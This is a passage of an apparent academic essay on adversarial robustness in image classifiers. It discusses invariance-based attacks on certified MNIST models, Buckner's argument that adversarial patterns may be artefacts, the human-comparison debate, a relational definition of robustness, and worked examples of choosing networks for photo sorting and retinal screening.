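Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that deep networks are too sensitive to changes that don't matter and too insensitive to many that do. They partly blamed the standard training loss, which does not push a network to use all the features relevant to a label. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that training a classifier to resist small perturbations could make it even less sensitive to changes that matter.

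To exploit it, an attacker reverses the usual procedure and changes the image until people give it a different label, while the classifier keeps the old one. If O(x) is the label people give to x, the attacker wants an x* with

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, built such images from MNIST digits. To alter an 8, for example, their program searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, such as a 3, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then used the differences between the two images to change the 8. They also made some images by hand. They counted an attack as successful if more than 70% of the people who labelled the altered image agreed on a new digit.

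| Largest change to any pixel | Success with the program | Success by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They tested a certified classifier on these images. For 87% of test images, a proof guaranteed that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter the classifier's correct label. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones, which is no better than guessing. Those figures are close to the shares of images on which the attack had failed to change the label people chose, 63% and 12%. The classifier kept its original labels, as the proof guaranteed, but the changes to the images had made many of those labels wrong.

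This also qualifies an earlier result from Yang and colleagues, who found no two MNIST training images of different classes closer together than 0.737. That distance seemed to leave plenty of room for a perturbation budget of 0.4, but they measured only the digits in the dataset, and people will also read a 3 in a faint or patchy image that nobody wrote.

Choosing a better budget does not solve the problem, because a change that alters what an image shows can be smaller than one that doesn't. Suppose an L2 change of 4 turns a 3 into a 5, while sliding the same 3 slightly sideways produces a change of 7. A classifier robust only to changes below 4 may still get the shifted 3 wrong, but one robust to all changes up to 7 has to call the 5 a 3. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple through a change with an L2 norm of 19, and they showed random noise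 of the same norm for comparison.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Anyone who had it could classify every new image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest.

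The objection is strongest when large changes are allowed. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit of 8/255 is about a seventh of the smallest distance between training images of different classes, and people still recognize the original object after changes that small. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which networks could withstand large changes, and they expect other tasks to show the same conflict once networks become robust enough. Even on MNIST, models trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended models.

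A norm ball, the set of all inputs within the perturbation budget of an original input, is a poor definition of the changes a classifier should ignore. Errors found with a small budget are still real, but when the budget is large, higher robust accuracy may mean a worse classifier.

### Artefacts and the riddle of induction

The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, challenges the other premise, that a system which had learned the right thing would ignore the perturbation. He starts from the relabelled-image experiment, in which perturbations carried patterns that predict the labels of normal photographs. A network that follows such a pattern is responding to more than noise. But Buckner thinks it would be hasty to conclude that the pattern is a real feature of cats or deer, because it could be a third thing, which he calls an artefact.

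An artefact comes partly from the instrument but can still be useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph indicates the position and brightness of the light source, although its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the jump. The overshoot marks the location of the jump but gives a false value for the signal there. Buckner also describes a forest near his cycling route in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a visual migraine. He had these migraines nowhere else in the country, so they predicted the forest perfectly, although nobody would call the migraines a feature of the forest.

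He uses Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" to ask which patterns deserve trust. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second implies that emeralds found after t will be blue. Objecting that grue mentions a time does not help, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" could define green as grue before t and bleen afterwards.

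Goodman concluded that people prefer green only because the word is entrenched in how they classify things. W. V. Quine offered some reassurance by arguing that evolution shaped people's sense of similarity, so the properties that seem natural to them tend to be ones that helped their ancestors survive.

A test set likewise cannot distinguish between rules that agree on every photograph in it. Buckner argues that Quine's answer justifies trusting natural-seeming properties because they have worked, but does not show that other properties would fail, least of all on problems our ancestors never faced. His example is protein folding, where the network AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins at its first competition. Buckner speculates that it succeeded by using complex patterns spread along the whole protein chain, similar to the fragile features in photographs.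 He says that whether science should rely on such patterns depends on whether they are artefacts.

He proposes three ways to find out:

- Researchers can classify the patterns and trace their causes. Engineers did this with the checkerboard textures in computer-generated images, which came from the step size of one operation, and could then reduce them.
- They can look for the same pattern with many different methods, which sociologists call triangulation.
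- They can intervene on the pattern and see whether anything else changes. Treating a migraine does nothing to a forest.

Later experiments give this programme mixed support. In something close to triangulation, Li and colleagues found that non-robust features help much less with other learning tasks, which suggests that many of them are artefacts of supervised training. But agreement between networks can mislead when the networks share a weakness, as they did in a small task studied by Stevinson and colleagues. Buckner foresaw this difficulty, since a researcher who does not know which design choice produces a pattern does not know what to vary. Intervention is more promising for proteins than for photographs, because editing a picture of a cat does not turn the animal into a deer, whether the edit adds faint speckle or antlers.

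Buckner goes further and says that there is usually no fact about what an artificially generated image "really" depicts. This is plausible for abstract patterns that an algorithm evolved. It is much less plausible for an altered photograph of a panda, because the alteration did not change which animal was in front of the camera. If a user wants to know which animal that was, "gibbon" is the wrong answer, even if the network detected a pattern that real gibbons share. Buckner's argument also cannot cover perturbations like Nakkiran's, which carried no predictive pattern. The argument gives good reason to think that these networks have learned something real, but little reason to call them dependable.

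### People as the yardstick

People also fail on inputs designed to fool them. Gilmer and colleagues mention camouflage, disguises, and smoke and mirrors, and add that an attacker may be able to fool a hand-written program too. Everyone would count as incompetent if one failure on a tailored input were enough to prove incompetence.

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), Buckner argues that critics of neural networks apply a double standard. He calls it "anthropofabulation", which means measuring a nonhuman against an exaggerated picture of human ability. Psychologists made this mistake when they compared chimpanzees' test scores with children's. The children sat on a caregiver's lap and faced a human experimenter, while the chimpanzees faced strangers of another species behind Plexiglas.

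Buckner finds the same unfairness in the usual reading of adversarial examples, drawing on Zhou and Firestone's point about classifiers that have to choose a label. He also finds it in complaints about training data. Critics might count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. At ten images a second, roughly the rate below which people stop seeing continuous motion, those ten minutes contain 6,000 images. Since the brain also replays experiences during sleep, he suggests a fair count would be tens of thousands.

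The charge is fair against anyone who treats adversarial errors as proof that networks see nothing the way people do. Firestone made a similar point about putting equal constraints on people and networks. But equal treatment does not make the effects equal in size, since the slightly altered pictures used by Veerabadran and colleagues swayed people far less than they swayed a separate network.

Familiarity also matters, because guards know about false beards and can check for them, whereas learned functions may fail in ways that, according to Gilmer and colleagues, "do not follow historical patterns of human, or even software, failures". Even if the comparison with doctors is unfair, that does not help a patient whose scan a network misreads. Buckner accepts that adversarial examples remain a practical security threat.

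### Robust to what, and by how much

A standard that every system fails is no use for choosing between systems. Every classifier in these experiments fails the strictest standard, which requires correct labels on every recognisable image. Robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget is more useful because it separates adversarially trained networks from one another, but almost all ordinary networks still score 0%.

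Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, think part of the trouble is the word "robust", which people use as if it described one thing by itself. On their account it describes a relation with four parts:

- the target, which is whatever should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy in use
- the modifier, which is whatever may change, such as the lighting
- the domain, which is the range of changes under consideration
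- the tolerance, which is how far the target may move before it no longer counts as stable

Some researchers would tolerate much less failure from a model that supports clinical decisions than from one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Which changes a model must withstand also depends on its use. Attacks may matter greatly for a self-driving car and not at all for an epidemiologist's model of a virus.

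This definition explains why some of the disputes made no progress. The certified MNIST classifier was robust if the target was its own label but failed badly if the target was agreement with people. Carlini and colleagues' demand for a threat model is a special case in which an attacker makes the changes. Somebody still has to decide which changes matter for a given use, and whether the target must hold under every change in the domain or only most of them.

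### Between the average and the worst case

Average accuracy is one possible standard, and robust accuracy, which measures the local worst case around each image, is another. For a classifier f and an image x with correct label y, two more are:

Probabilistic robustness: P( f(x + δ) = y ), where δ is random

Realistic threat: P( f is right on every input this attacker could and would supply )

Probabilistic robustness allows errors near an image if random changes rarely produce them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured it for 229 models on seven datasets. They also reported a stricter measure, the share of images that keep the correct label in a set proportion of random trials, such as 99%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, about the usual attack budget, average probabilistic robustness was 97.6% and the stricter figure was 89.8%.

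Both figures leave out images that the network got wrong even without noise. Zhang and colleagues reason that keeping a wrong label under noise is no achievement. That is true, but the error still affects users, so the table counts those images as failures by multiplying the reported noise scores by ordinary accuracy. For example, 97.64% of 94.85% is 92.6%.

| Training method | No change | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | Strongest attack |
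|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0% |
| On images with random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.3% |

The attack column does not distinguish the first two networks, although one handles heavy noise far better than the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", while acknowledging that it lowers ordinary accuracy. When the score includes that loss, the adversarially trained network scores nine points lower than the ordinary one under light noise and higher only under heavy noise.

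A probabilistic score also depends on which random changes the tester chooses, and independent noise on every pixel resembles few of the changes that real photographs undergo. Gilmer and colleagues suggest testing on whole families of harmless changes that the designers kept out of training. The result is still an average, but a model cannot do well merely by having seen the same changes before.

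### A photo sorter and a medical screen

Suppose two buyers must each choose between the ordinary and the adversarially trained network in the table. One wants to sort family photographs and the other wants to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. (Real networks for these tasks would have different scores. The borrowed figures only make the arithmetic concrete.)

On 10,000 family photographs, the ordinary network makes 515 mistakes and the adversarially trained one makes 1,617. Light noise raises these to about 740 and 1,650. In the local worst case, where each photograph is given the most damaging small change, the ordinary network fails on all 10,000 and the adversarially trained one on 5,366. But a realistic threat model for a family album contains no attacker, so the relevant figures are 515 and 1,617. A buyer who chose by the local worst case would accept 1,102 extra mistakes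 for protection the album does not need.

For the medical screen, average accuracy is a bad guide even without noise or attacks. If 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease, a screen that clears everyone is 99% accurate. The hospital should count missed cases instead. If each network detects the disease at the rates in the table, the ordinary network misses about 5 of the 100 cases on clean photographs and the other misses about 16. On images as noisy as the worst in the table, the ordinary network misses about 55 and the other about 20. The right choice of network depends on how noisy the hospital's cameras are, which the hospital can test. Freiesleben and Grote cite a field study in Thailand in which a network that had matched certified eye doctors could not grade many of the images because clinics had taken them in poor light.

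In the local worst case, one network misses 100 cases and the other about 54. These figures apply when someone alters sick patients' scans to look healthy, which few people would want to do. A clinic paid for each treatment has a more plausible motive for tampering, but it would want healthy patients flagged as sick. It could alter pixels to cause that error, or it could submit a sick patient's scan under a healthy patient's name. The network would then read the scan correctly, and the healthy patient would still be flagged. Making the network robust to pixel changes would not prevent this substitution, but checking where each file came from would.

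If the hospital still worries about altered pixels, it can use Goodfellow's weighting of attacked and ordinary inputs to compare the two networks. With clean cameras, and if all errors are equally serious, the adversarially trained network has higher overall accuracy only when attackers alter more than about 19% of the photographs. But if the hospital can accept at most two missed cases in 100, neither network is good enough, even on clean photographs.
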